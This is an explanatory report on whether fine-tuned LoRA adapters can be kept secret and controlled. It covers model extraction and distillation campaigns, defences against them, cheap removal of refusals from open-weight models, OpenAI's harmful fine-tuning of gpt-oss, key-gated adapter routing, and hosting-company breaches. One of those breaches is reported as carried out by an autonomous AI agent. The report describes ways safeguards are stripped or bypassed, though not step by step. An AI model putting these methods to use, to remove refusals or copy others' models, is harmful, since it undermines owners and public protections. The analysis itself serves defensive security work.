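When the service returned only labels, both kinds of inference did no better than chance. Inference from freely generated text was also close to chance, even when the researchers could see the logits. The adapted and base models soon generate different words, and after that their logits differ partly because they are continuing different texts. When both models were limited to a single-token answer, so that they started from the same text, the classifier was right every time. That test used token logits, which most chatbots don't show.

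Inferring the adapter's structure first didn't reduce the number of queries needed to copy the model. In all three runs, a substitute trained directly on the model's answers needed 100 queries to reach 80 percent agreement with it, while one that spent some queries on inferring the structure needed 200. At the maximum number of queries, the second approach was slightly better, with 81.1 percent agreement against 79.1. In a separate comparison of finished copies, training a full substitute and then converting it into an adapter gave 56.3 percent agreement. Training an adapter with the inferred structure used less than a quarter of the resources but gave 37.7 percent, barely better than guessing among the task's three possible answers.

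These results suggest that an adapter's design is hard to infer from labels or text, but they don't show that returning only labels protects the capability, because a copier can imitate what an adapter does without learning its rank. The bird classifiers that Wang and colleagues trained on labels alone were 67 percent accurate on 200 species.

Yao and colleagues had more success at recognising an exact version of an adapter. They compared pairs of services that used the same adapter with pairs whose adapters shared a task, base model, type and rank but were trained separately. Their method had an AUC of 0.940, meaning a matching pair scored higher than a non-matching pair 94 percent of the time. With a threshold meant to catch 95 percent of matches, it wrongly linked 10 percent of non-matching pairs. The test covered only five services and required full logits. An owner could use the method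 to look for unauthorised copies of the file, and a copier could use it to find out when the owner has replaced the adapter.

### Language models that return only text

Training a language model on text that another model generated is a form of distillation, and it is common and often legitimate. *DistillGuard* (2026) lists Alpaca, Vicuna and WizardLM as open models that gained substantial abilities by training on proprietary models' answers.

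*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared six text-only attacks under the same conditions. The model being copied was Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights, and the copies started from Llama 3.1 with eight billion. With 1,000 queries, the simplest attack, which trains directly on the larger model's answers, produced a copy that averaged 61.1 percent on six tests. More elaborate training methods scored between 55.8 and 61.1 percent. The simplest attack's score stayed about the same between 100 and 10,000 queries, so much of that ability may have been in the smaller Llama model from the start. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how the attacks compare than of how much capability they transferred.

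It also showed that an attacker can copy a model's skill without copying much of its style. One attack, Model Leeching, keeps only the extracted answer from the victim's text. Its substitute scored 61.05 percent on the tests, almost the same as the simplest attack, but only 0.07 on a measure of how closely its writing resembled the victim's, compared with 0.34 for the simplest attack. The solutions alone might be enough to copy an adapter that solves chemistry problems, but copying the marketing company's letter-writing adapter would also require its style.

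Developers have reported much larger campaigns. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax's share was over 13 million. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of collecting a further 28.8 million exchanges through nearly 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to TIC's en la Web's *25.000 cuentas falsas para clonar Claude* (2026).

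These are accusations by a company that competes with the accused, though US government agencies have made similar ones. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* points out that the disclosures don't measure how much distillation contributed to China's AI industry as a whole. The accusations also concern general-purpose models, whose base weights the accused companies didn't have. When an adapter sits on a public base model, there is much less to copy, and the 10,000 queries in the image experiments are about a three-thousandth of the number in the alleged Alibaba campaign.

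A copy may also be easier to misuse than the original. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) criticizes companies for releasing distilled models without safeguards in proportion to the models' abilities. If the adapter's owner screens requests on its server, the copier's customers can avoid that screening by using the copy.

### Rate limits

A limit on queries per account is simple to enforce, but someone copying an adapter can open more accounts. The 28.8 million exchanges in the Alibaba allegation come to about 1,150 per account, or 26 a day. Many ordinary customers send more than that. At that rate, sending 10,000 queries would take one account more than a year but 40 accounts only about ten days.

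Limits work better if accounts are hard to obtain. An owner with a dozen vetted customers can check each one and investigate an unexpected increase in traffic, which is harder for a public service. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copiers' requests with those of legitimate customers. AI News' *Anthropic Claude faces industrial scale AI model distillation* reports Anthropic's advice to strengthen identity checks for educational, research and start-up accounts, and to look for coordinated activity across accounts.

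### Restricting or altering the answers

Owners can withhold hidden representations and logits, which most customers can easily do without. These outputs gave the closest copies in the experiments by Xie and colleagues. Partial restrictions may have no effect. Yao and colleagues found that rounding logits to two decimal places or showing only the top few did not make an adapter's type and rank harder to infer.

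When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, that reasoning is especially valuable to anyone trying to copy the model. As 许 reported in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, Anthropic trained student models on the output of Claude Opus 4.8. A student that saw the full reasoning scored 80.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, while one that saw only summaries scored 71.8 percent. Hiding the full reasoning evidently made the copy worse, but it could still fix most of the bugs.

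Anthropic has since made the full reasoning harder to obtain. New API accounts can no longer edit the conversation around a block of reasoning, a technique Anthropic describes as common in large-scale distillation. Classifiers block attempts to extract the reasoning, such as requests for Claude to translate it into another language. Accounts that keep trying get stricter usage limits and have to pay for blocked requests. Anthropic says early evidence suggests these methods reduced the data distillers harvested by 90 to 99 percent.

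Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports a reduction in reasoning tokens, which doesn't measure how good the resulting copies are. Cutting 28.8 million exchanges by 99 percent would still leave 288,000, which could be enough to copy a narrow skill. The safeguards were also expensive. 许 reports that Anthropic turned away trillions of tokens of paying traffic and that some developers had to change their software. A small company with one valuable adapter may not be able to afford such measures.

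An owner can also alter the model's answers to make them less useful for training. Liu and colleagues tested three such methods, and none worked well against every attack. One, ADS, weakened an attack that uses follow-up questions but had little effect on simple training on the victim model's answers. *DistillGuard* also found that defences applied to the output were generally insufficient.

Tests of these defences may also stop too early. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a capable copier would follow distillation with reinforcement learning, and that defences that look effective before that stage give a false sense of security. If a task has checkable answers, the copier may need the original model only to give the copy a good starting point, and can then improve the copy without it.

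### Detecting the copier

Detection works best when the copier's questions look unusual. Liu and colleagues found that two detectors caught an attack that generates its questions from templates and follow-ups, but mostly failed to distinguish ordinary-looking questions from normal use. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* lists other signs, including very high volume, repetitive prompts and a concentration on narrow abilities. Narrow use is a less helpful sign for an adapter, because honest customers also use it for one narrow task.

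The owner of an adapter could answer suspected extraction requests with the base model alone instead of refusing them. A copier who already has the base model would learn nothing about the adapter from those answers. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* quotes a similar policy from Anthropic, which uses a weaker model to answer requests that its classifiers associate with distillation and tells the user. If the adapter's owner also announced the switch, the copier could discard the base model's answers and try again from another account.

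## Can others train the same capability without the adapter?

Training an equivalent adapter takes a capable base model, data or a way to score attempts, computing power, and skill. Keeping the original file private means outsiders have to pay to train their own adapter instead of downloading one, but it doesn't restrict their access to what they need to do it. The cost ranges from a few dollars to more than any outsider could afford, depending on the adapter.

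| Ingredient | What outsiders can usually get | What the owner may be able to deny them |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Any open-weight model, including the owner's own base if it is public | A better private base model, until an open one catches up |
| Data or scores | Public datasets, tasks that software can check, text from other models | Private records, expert labels, an expensive grader |
| Computing | Rented processors | Nothing |
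| Skill | Tutorials, published settings, finished models | Unpublished settings and the lessons of failed runs |

The ingredients can partly replace one another. In the TinyLoRA experiments, a model with good mathematical pretraining needed very little further training to do well, so a better open-weight model can reduce how much retraining anyone needs to do. Outsiders who lack data can also collect answers from the owner's hosted model, but none of the cases below depended on that.

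### Nine dollars for a reasoning adapter

In *Tina*, Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) tested how cheaply they could improve a model's reasoning. They used reinforcement learning on public mathematics problems to train LoRA adapters for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, an open-weight model with 1.5 billion weights. They trained on two NVIDIA L40S processors, which rented for about $1 an hour each.

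Their best adapter raised the model's score on AIME 2024 from 23.3 to 43.3 percent, or from 7 of the 30 problems to 13. The model's average over six tests of mathematics and science rose from 41.2 to 50.6 percent. Training the adapter cost about $8 and testing it $1. Four of the five main adapters had higher averages than models that other groups produced by training all the weights on the same problems.

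The $9 doesn't cover all the work. The best version came about halfway through the data, and someone who didn't know that would have to save and test several versions, which cost $31 in this case. The paper's experiments cost $526 in total. Wang, Asilis and colleagues also appear to have picked the best version by its scores on the same six tests, which would make it look somewhat better than it is.

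The nine dollars covered only the last step, and Wang, Asilis and colleagues got the earlier work for free. DeepSeek had already taught the base model to reason by training it on the output of its much larger R1 model. Other groups had collected the problems, written most of the software and found workable settings, which the team largely left unchanged.

Keeping one problem set private would hardly have raised that price. The researchers tried seven sets, with between 1,390 and 93,700 problems, and the averages all fell between 48.2 and 50.6 percent. The smallest set gave 48.5 percent for $8 in total. If the cost rose in proportion to model size, the same run on a model with 150 billion weights would still cost only about $800.

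### Removing a model's refusals

Removing refusals can also be cheap, because the model doesn't have to learn anything new about the subjects it refuses to discuss. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish removed nearly all refusals from Meta's Llama 2-Chat models with one processor and less than $200 (*LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, 2023). On a set of 783 harmful requests, the original 70-billion-weight model refused 95 percent and the adapted model refused 0.6 percent. The adapted model also scored about a point higher on each of two general tests.

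They then considered two risks when deciding what to publish. Someone might misuse the adapted model directly, so they kept its weights private and took precautions against theft. Someone might also repeat the work, so they withheld the training data and the exact methods. They did publish the results, and urged developers to assess the risks of fine-tuning before releasing a model's weights. They withheld more than most adapter owners do, which at least kept their own project from making misuse easier.

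Meta couldn't keep unrestricted versions of Llama 2 out of circulation. Other people published "uncensored" variants of the seven-billion-weight model within two days of its release, according to Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*. They put the cost of one uncensored 70-billion-weight version at about $200, compared with $3 million to $6 million to rent the computing for training Llama 2 70B from scratch. Because Meta had released the trained weights, others didn't have to pay for that training.

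Such models are now common. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed. This count doesn't show how many of the models work well or how many are near-duplicates. But Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, cite earlier research showing that cybercriminals increasingly run malicious services on uncensored models.

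Removing refusals doesn't always take an adapter, either. Stokel-Walker reports that in 2024, Andrew Arditi and colleagues found that a small part of a model's internals can determine whether it refuses a request. When they removed that part, models became much more willing to answer. A public tool called Heretic now removes refusals from mainstream models. So even if an owner withholds a refusal-removing adapter for a popular open-weight model, most interested people can already get the same capability, often without training anything.

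### OpenAI's harmful versions of gpt-oss

Teaching a model a new skill can be much harder, and an adapter that is cheap to train may not be useful. Gopal and colleagues spent about $20 training an uncensored Llama 2 on scientific papers from a specialised field, and saw no appreciable improvement in its accuracy or abilities. Perhaps the papers were a poor choice of training data, or the base model was too weak to use them.

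OpenAI ran a far more ambitious test in 2025, before publishing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers trained harmful versions of the model to estimate what other people could achieve with it. They assumed an adversary with technical expertise, good training software, specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the ability to build a comparable model from scratch.

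They first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero while preserving its general ability. They then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they used reinforcement learning on a mixture of public and internal datasets and let the model browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are practice exercises in finding and exploiting security flaws. They compared the results with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3.

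In biology, the training improved many scores substantially. The harmful version still scored lower than o3 on all of OpenAI's own tests except one, where it scored a point higher. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

In cybersecurity, the training made no clear difference. The improvement on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error. In simulated computer networks, every model failed every task unless the researchers gave it hints. Other training and sampling methods added no more than four percentage points.

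OpenAI's threshold for concern was "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. Its Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model didn't reach that level in either field, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI released the original model and withheld the harmful versions.

The biology result suggests that an adversary with a small budget could have got much of the benefit. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the browser and the removal of refusals, and Lermen and colleagues had removed refusals from a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $200. In cybersecurity, the model failed mostly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools and abandoned promising approaches too soon. Specialised training did little to fix these general faults, so an adversary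 might have gained more by waiting for a better base model.

The study may also have underestimated what a determined adversary could do. The researchers used fairly small training sets and simple software tools, and did no additional pretraining. They also didn't give the rival open-weight models the same harmful training, so the comparison understates those models' capabilities.

Two government bodies have since assessed newer open-weight models, but neither repeated this experiment. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested a Chinese model released in June 2026 with its built-in safeguards in place. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the same model for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* but didn't try specialised training to draw out more capability. Both therefore measured less capability than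 an adversary could obtain.

Even so, GLM-5.2 reached about step 11 of a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The networks in OpenAI's study were different, so the results aren't directly comparable. But a reassuring result for gpt-oss in 2025 is weak evidence of what someone could do by fine-tuning an open-weight model released in 2026.

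### Waiting for a better base model

If the owner built the adapter on an open-weight model, an outsider can start from the same model. If the owner's base model is private, the outsider needs a public one of similar ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long such models take to appear. For each major open-weight release, it counts the days since a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a general index of ability. The lag was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3.

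This table compares his two most recent results with the government assessments:

| Assessment | Open-weight model | Closed model of similar ability | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, general ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | Claude Fable 5.1 | 64 days |
| Raschka, general ability | Amazon Ergo (December 2026) | Claude Fable 5 | 175 days |
| CAISI, general ability | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
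| CAISI, cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| AISI, short cybersecurity tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| AISI, long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) gives a similar gap of about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. The gap widens until a better open-weight model is released. By 3 December 2026, Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind, because no better open-weight model had appeared in the 29 days since its release. His figures show no steady trend, but AISI found that the gap in cybersecurity had narrowed from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months.

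These comparisons use public models, so a laboratory's unreleased models may be further ahead. They also measure general or widely studied abilities, which many companies are competing to improve. An adapter for an obscure industrial process could keep its advantage for much longer, because there may be no one else working on it.

For popular skills, waiting for a new base model may cost less than retraining. The new model may be able to do with a short prompt what its predecessor needed an adapter for. An outsider then needs no training data, only enough computing power to run the model. That can still be expensive for the largest models. CAISI, for example, rented several kinds of data-centre processor to test GLM-5.2.

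### Generating adapters and moving them between models

People can also avoid ordinary training by having a neural network generate the adapter. Text-to-LoRA, which researchers at the Japanese company Sakana AI published in 2025, takes a written description of a task and outputs a LoRA adapter in a single pass. The user needs no training examples for the task and no training run, but the developers must first train the generator on existing adapters or on examples from many other tasks.

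A generator like this could make common skills very easy to reproduce, but it can't supply information that neither it nor the base model contains. At one bit per token, a 100-word description contains less than 200 bits, while the million random account numbers in the earlier example contain about 33 million bits. The description might be enough to produce an adapter that formats bank records correctly, but not one that reproduces their contents.

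Other methods move an adapter from one base model to another. They need an adapter to start with, so they can't reproduce the withheld one for someone who has never had the file. After a leak, though, a thief could use them to transfer the stolen adapter to newer base models instead of retraining it. Someone could also transfer a public adapter that does a similar job, in which case withholding protects only the capabilities that the public adapter lacks.

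### Data and graders that outsiders lack

Private data, such as the confidential engineering records in the earlier example, is often the owner's best protection. Other data might not be secret but still require expertise that few people have to produce. Wallace and colleagues note that a novice would probably lack the expertise to assemble some of their biology datasets.

Their experiment also shows the limits of substitutes for such data. At the start, the model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The researchers used o3 to generate extra training examples for this task, but the trained model still fell short of the experts.

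One of the tests required procedures that nobody could find online, so scientists with PhDs wrote down ones they had used themselves. The test used 52 of the more than 100 procedures collected, with three questions about each. Twelve experts answered some of the questions to provide a human score for comparison. Someone could turn material like this into training data, but an outsider would first have to find and pay the scientists.

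The cost of scoring attempts matters as much as the cost of examples. Suppose reinforcement learning on some task needs 10,000 scored attempts. If software can check the answers, scoring costs almost nothing. If an expert charging $100 an hour has to spend 15 minutes on each attempt, scoring costs $250,000. If each attempt requires a week-long laboratory experiment, hardly anyone could train a model this way.

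Attempts can be expensive even when scoring is automatic. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token attempt at one of its simulated attacks costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' list prices. Ten thousand such attempts would cost about $460,000 and $11,900 respectively. The cheaper model also doesn't get as far. Reinforcement learning needs some successful attempts, and no model succeeded in OpenAI's simulated networks without hints.

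A well-funded company can overcome some of these obstacles. Z.ai, the company behind the GLM models, trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, beating the closed model Claude Fable 5. An individual criminal would struggle to build the same practice environments, but anyone who downloads GLM-5.3 gets the skills it learned in them.

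Reasoning models show how quickly an advantage in training methods can disappear. OpenAI introduced o1-preview in September 2024 and kept its weights and training method private. DeepSeek published the weights of R1 in January 2025, 130 days behind the closed models by Raschka's measure. DeepSeek also released the small distilled model that Wang, Asilis and colleagues improved for $9 a few months later. That model was far weaker than R1, so they hadn't reproduced R1 for $9. But once one well-funded group had released its weights, people with very little money could work on the same kind of skill.

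### What a delay is worth

Withholding an adapter can be worthwhile even if others eventually train the same capability. A company may earn enough from six months without competition to pay for the training. A six-month delay can also prevent six months of harm to society and give defenders time to prepare.

Anthropic makes this case for restricting Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model it announced in April 2026. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, call it the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattack tools from start to finish on its own. Anthropic gave access to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Within five months, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which Fasano and colleagues say also has strong cyber abilities.

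Anthropic has an interest in defending its release policy, but other evidence also suggests the head start was real. In July, CAISI published results for ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets toward turning a known flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview scored 57.2 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent. CAISI thought GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity when it came out. The number of vulnerabilities found may overstate the benefit, though, because attackers can keep using a flaw until someone fixes it and users install the update.

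The delay would probably have been shorter if Anthropic had published the base model and withheld only an adapter. Competitors would then have had to repeat only the fine-tuning, instead of producing a whole model of similar ability.

Z.ai's own delay was much shorter. On 14 August 2026 the company said it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls, Axios reports. During that time, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments. 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026) reports that on 31 August a start-up called Abliteration launched a version with the refusals removed. Users had little need for this version, because Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past the original model's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated tests.

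Withholding an adapter also raises the skill that misuse requires. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves, but that this is different from making models without safeguards available to everyone. Someone who can use a chatbot but can't train a model may never get past this skill barrier. The barrier lasts only until someone else publishes a substitute, and thousands of substitutes for refusal removal are already public. For an adapter that depends on private data or expert grading, the barrier could last for years if the owner keeps the file and the training data from leaking.

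## Can a hosting company or a device keep adapters secret and control their use?

A hosting company can let customers use an adapter without giving them the file, and can cut off any customer's access at any time, which nobody can do once the file is published. A hosted adapter is only as safe as the host's systems and the passwords and keys that open them. Keeping an adapter secret on a customer's own device is harder, because the customer controls everything on it except a small protected part of the processor.

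### One base model, many adapters

A server that hosts adapters keeps one copy of the base model in the memory of its graphics processors, and a library of adapters in cheaper storage. It handles a request like this:

1. The customer's software sends a prompt, the name of an adapter and an API key, which is a secret string that identifies the account.
2. The server checks that the key is valid and that the account has permission to use that adapter.
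3. If the adapter's A and B matrices aren't already on the graphics processor, the server loads them.
4. At each adapted matrix, the server computes Wx and adds (α/r)BAx.
5. The server returns the answer and logs the account, the adapter and the time, and sometimes the text as well.

A server can process requests for different adapters together because they all use the same W to compute Wx. Only the second term depends on the adapter, and it takes little computation. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix and a rank-16 adapter, it requires less than 1 percent as many multiplications as Wx. Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2023) used this approach in *S-LoRA* to serve thousands of adapters from a single graphics processor.

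The owner's rules take effect in the second step. If the server looked up the adapter by name without checking the account, any customer who guessed the name could use someone else's adapter. To revoke a customer's access, the owner removes a line from the list of permissions, and the customer's next request fails. The owner can also replace a faulty adapter for everyone at once and search the logs for accounts with unusual activity. But a customer who collected 10,000 answers before losing access can still use them to train a substitute.

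Many owners rent this service instead of running it themselves, so they have to trust the host's staff, software and suppliers with the adapter file.

### Adapters as permissions

An organisation can also use adapters to control which users get which information. Fleshman, Khan and colleagues proposed an early version in *AdapterSwap* (2024). They divided a collection of documents into groups and trained a separate adapter on each. When a user asks a question, the system combines the relevant adapters that the user is allowed to use. Someone without permission to see personnel files gets answers from a model that was never trained on them, so no prompt can extract them. To delete a document, the organisation retrains only the small adapter for that document's group.

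*SecureGate* (Shaaban and Elmahallawy, 2026) applies the idea to organisations that train a model together without sharing their raw data. Each organisation trains a secure adapter on text with names and other personal details masked, and a revealing adapter on the original text. The organisations pool what the secure adapters learn, but each keeps its revealing adapter to itself. A user who puts the right key in front of a prompt gets the revealing adapter, and everyone else gets the secure one.

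The researchers measured leakage by removing a personal detail from passages in the training data and checking which of 50 candidates the model rated most likely to fill the gap. Random guessing would be right 2 percent of the time. On judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, with ten organisations and a one-billion-weight Llama model, the attack succeeded 4.2 percent of the time without the key. The paper reports an average of 25.2 percent with the key, although its figures for the ten organisations average 29.1 percent. Its headline result, a 31.66-fold reduction in leakage, comes from a single organisation, with a different model and dataset. Choosing the adapter made each request take about 13 percent longer.

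Their later system, LOCKET, drops the joint training and examines the lock more closely. Shaaban and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing*, make each key a single new token that exists only in the organisation's private copy of the tokenizer, the software that turns text into tokens. Routing takes two passes:

1. The key goes at the very start of the prompt. The base model processes it without any adapter, and a small neural network reads the hidden representation at that position and picks one adapter.
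2. The server removes the key, switches on the chosen adapter and generates the answer. If the key is wrong or missing, it uses the defended adapter, which learned from masked text.

Language models of this kind process text from left to right, so the hidden representation at the key's position can't depend on later text. Nothing a user writes after that position can therefore make the router choose the revealing adapter. Shaaban and Elmahallawy tried 3,922 prompts, including jailbreaks and damaged keys, and the router chose correctly every time. They also replaced the key with each of the 128,259 tokens in the vocabulary, and only the real key worked. The keys have 20 random letters and digits, or about 119 bits, so guessing one is practically impossible.

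These are the results of the 50-candidate attack for people's names in the court judgments:

| Model | Correct key | Wrong key or none |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 29.4% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 22.7% | 5.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 65.8% | 6.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 46.0% | 11.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.6% | 7.5% |

The figures in the right-hand column are well above 2 percent, but much of that may not be leakage from the private data. In another test with the smallest Llama model, an adapter trained only on Yelp reviews picked the right name in the court judgments 7.7 percent of the time, and one trained only on emails from the energy company Enron did so 10.4 percent of the time. Some names are probably easy to guess from the surrounding text, or the cases may have been in the base model's pretraining data.

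An attacker who let the model generate text and searched it for personal details from the training data did much worse without the key. With the key, the attacker found 3 details in 500 generated texts and 46 in 15,000, but never more than 3 without it over the same range.

Shaaban and Elmahallawy also tested whether an attacker could tell which documents the model had trained on, and masking didn't fully prevent this. With the key, an attacker comparing a training document with an unseen one could pick out the training document 69 percent of the time, where chance is 50 percent. Without the key, the figure was still 63 percent, because the defended adapter had trained on the same documents with only the personal details masked. It fell to 50 percent when they trained the defended adapter with differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit the influence of any one document.

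LOCKET's two adapters and router take up only about 66 MB, and choosing an adapter adds less than 4 percent to the total response time. But an ordinary server could choose the adapter without a neural network by looking up the key in a table, and it would also be right every time. Most of the protection comes from training the adapters on different data and keeping them on the server, which AdapterSwap already did.

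Shaaban and Elmahallawy assume an attacker who can only send queries and read answers. Someone who steals a key gets the revealing adapter until the organisation revokes the key, which means replacing it and briefly retraining the router. They leave out misuse by authorised insiders because it looks the same as legitimate use.

### When the adapter is the lock

He, Duddu and Asokan (2025), in *LOCKET*, gave the same name to a system that works in the opposite way. They imagine a chatbot company that charges extra for mathematics or programming. The base model already has these skills, and each adapter makes it refuse to use one of them. The server checks what a customer has paid for and attaches a refusal adapter for each skill they haven't bought. The company relies on its normal login, so customers have no separate password to share.

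At first, combining several of these adapters made the model answer every prompt with "Sorry, sorry, sorry", because their effects added up. To fix this, He and colleagues limited the largest singular value of the combined update. In one of their models, the limit was 0.8 times the largest singular value of any single adapter. If three adapters each have a largest singular value of 1 and all push in the same direction, their sum has a largest singular value of 3, which the server scales down to 0.8.

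In tests of four skills on three models, the models scored zero on locked skills and lost at most 7 percentage points on the others. Attacks with specially written prompts got past the lock at most 5 percent of the time. The same attacks succeeded up to 97 percent of the time against an older method, which trains the whole model to refuse unless the prompt contains a password.

These results hold only while the company keeps the base model on its servers. Anyone who has the base weights can run them without the refusal adapters and get every skill for free. He and colleagues assume that customers never have access to the weights. They note that in earlier work, people who had the weights could restore locked skills by fine-tuning.

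The two designs also fail differently if a software fault makes the server skip the adapter. In the 2026 system, the customer gets the base model, which never learned the private information from the organisation's documents. In the 2025 system, the customer gets everything the company meant to charge for. An owner who wants to withhold a capability should therefore put the capability, rather than the refusal, in the adapter.

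### The Fireworks AI breaches

A host's access rules don't help if an intruder bypasses them. Fireworks AI, an American company that runs and fine-tunes open-weight models for more than 10,000 customers, had two breaches in October 2026.

On 6 October, Fireworks found that someone was misusing its internal credentials, the passwords and keys that its systems and staff use. The intruder reached the settings for customers' evaluation jobs, where customers had stored API keys and other secrets. Fireworks said at first that it had no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets or training data. It has not explained how the intruder got the credentials. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) summarises both of the company's bulletins.

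*AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that the second breach came through an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. The provider had a security incident on 23 October. The next day, the intruder went through the provider to reach Fireworks' development machines and run an unauthorised job, which exposed more customer data. According to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a person familiar with the matter said this breach involved tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data.

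On 9 November, Fireworks revised its account of the first breach to say that the intruder had also reached account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" (quoted in Claims Journal). David describes the last item as incomplete model weights, as does *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026). None of these reports mentions adapters, and "incomplete" might refer to an unfinished training run or to part of a larger file, so this isn't a confirmed case of adapter theft.

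The stolen datasets may matter as much as the weights, because a thief with a customer's fine-tuning examples and a public base model doesn't need the adapter file.

The breach also spread to customers' own systems:

| Customer | What happened |
|---|---|
| Uber | The intruder used Fireworks' valid credentials to read driver's licence data in a cloud environment that Uber had built for the company. Uber's alerts didn't go off. |
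| Cursor | A key that Cursor had given Fireworks opened a store of records from its coding agents. Credentials in those records led to a tampered software extension, which Cursor's marketplace served for about 11 hours. |
| Notion | The intruder reached chat transcripts from Notion's AI features. |

Arghire (2026) reports in *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* that under 1 percent of Notion workspaces were affected. David cautions that none of the public statements confirms that a single intrusion caused all three incidents.

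Revocation came too late in the Uber case. Fireworks began containing the breach on 6 October, the intruder read Uber's data on 7 October, and Uber cut the connection on 9 October, when Fireworks told it what had happened. To shut out an intruder, a host has to find every credential the intruder holds, including those for other companies' systems.

Fireworks has since revoked the affected credentials and isolated the compromised systems. It also switched off self-service uploading and downloading of datasets for some of its services, 杨 reports. By default, its inference service doesn't keep customers' prompts and answers, and Fireworks has found no evidence that any leaked from that service. That default didn't protect the Notion transcripts. A host can't apply the same default to adapters, because it has to store an adapter to serve it.

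Intruders have also breached other companies that hold models or the keys to them. SecurityWeek reports that intruders got into a cloud account at Braintrust, which helps companies test and monitor AI systems, and probably obtained the API keys that customers used to reach AI models. Braintrust discovered the breach on 4 May 2026. In July, an intruder reached some internal datasets and several service credentials at Hugging Face. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous AI agent system carried out that attack from start to finish. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models.

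### How small files get out

An intruder who has reached the right server can copy an adapter much faster than a full model. Over a connection of 200 megabits per second, the 84 MB adapter for Llama 3.1 8B takes less than four seconds to copy. The 16 GB model takes almost 11 minutes, and a model with a trillion one-byte weights takes about 11 hours.

This difference in size matters most when the owner is watching for large transfers. In 2025, Anthropic began limiting how fast data could leave the systems that hold its model weights, so that a theft would take long enough for someone to notice. If a host let out no more than 1 GB of unexplained data a day, stealing the trillion-weight model would take nearly three years, while stealing the 84 MB adapter would take two hours. The adapter is also about the size of a short video, so its transfer is unlikely to stand out in a busy company's traffic.

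Adapters also tend to exist in more places. A host copies them between storage and whichever machines need them, and the owner may have other copies on training machines and laptops.

A stolen adapter does little without its base model, so the thief also has to steal that much larger file unless it is public. An adapter's small size makes it easier to protect. Its owner can run 84 MB of weights on a few heavily guarded machines or inside a secure enclave, where a whole model would be slow or wouldn't fit.

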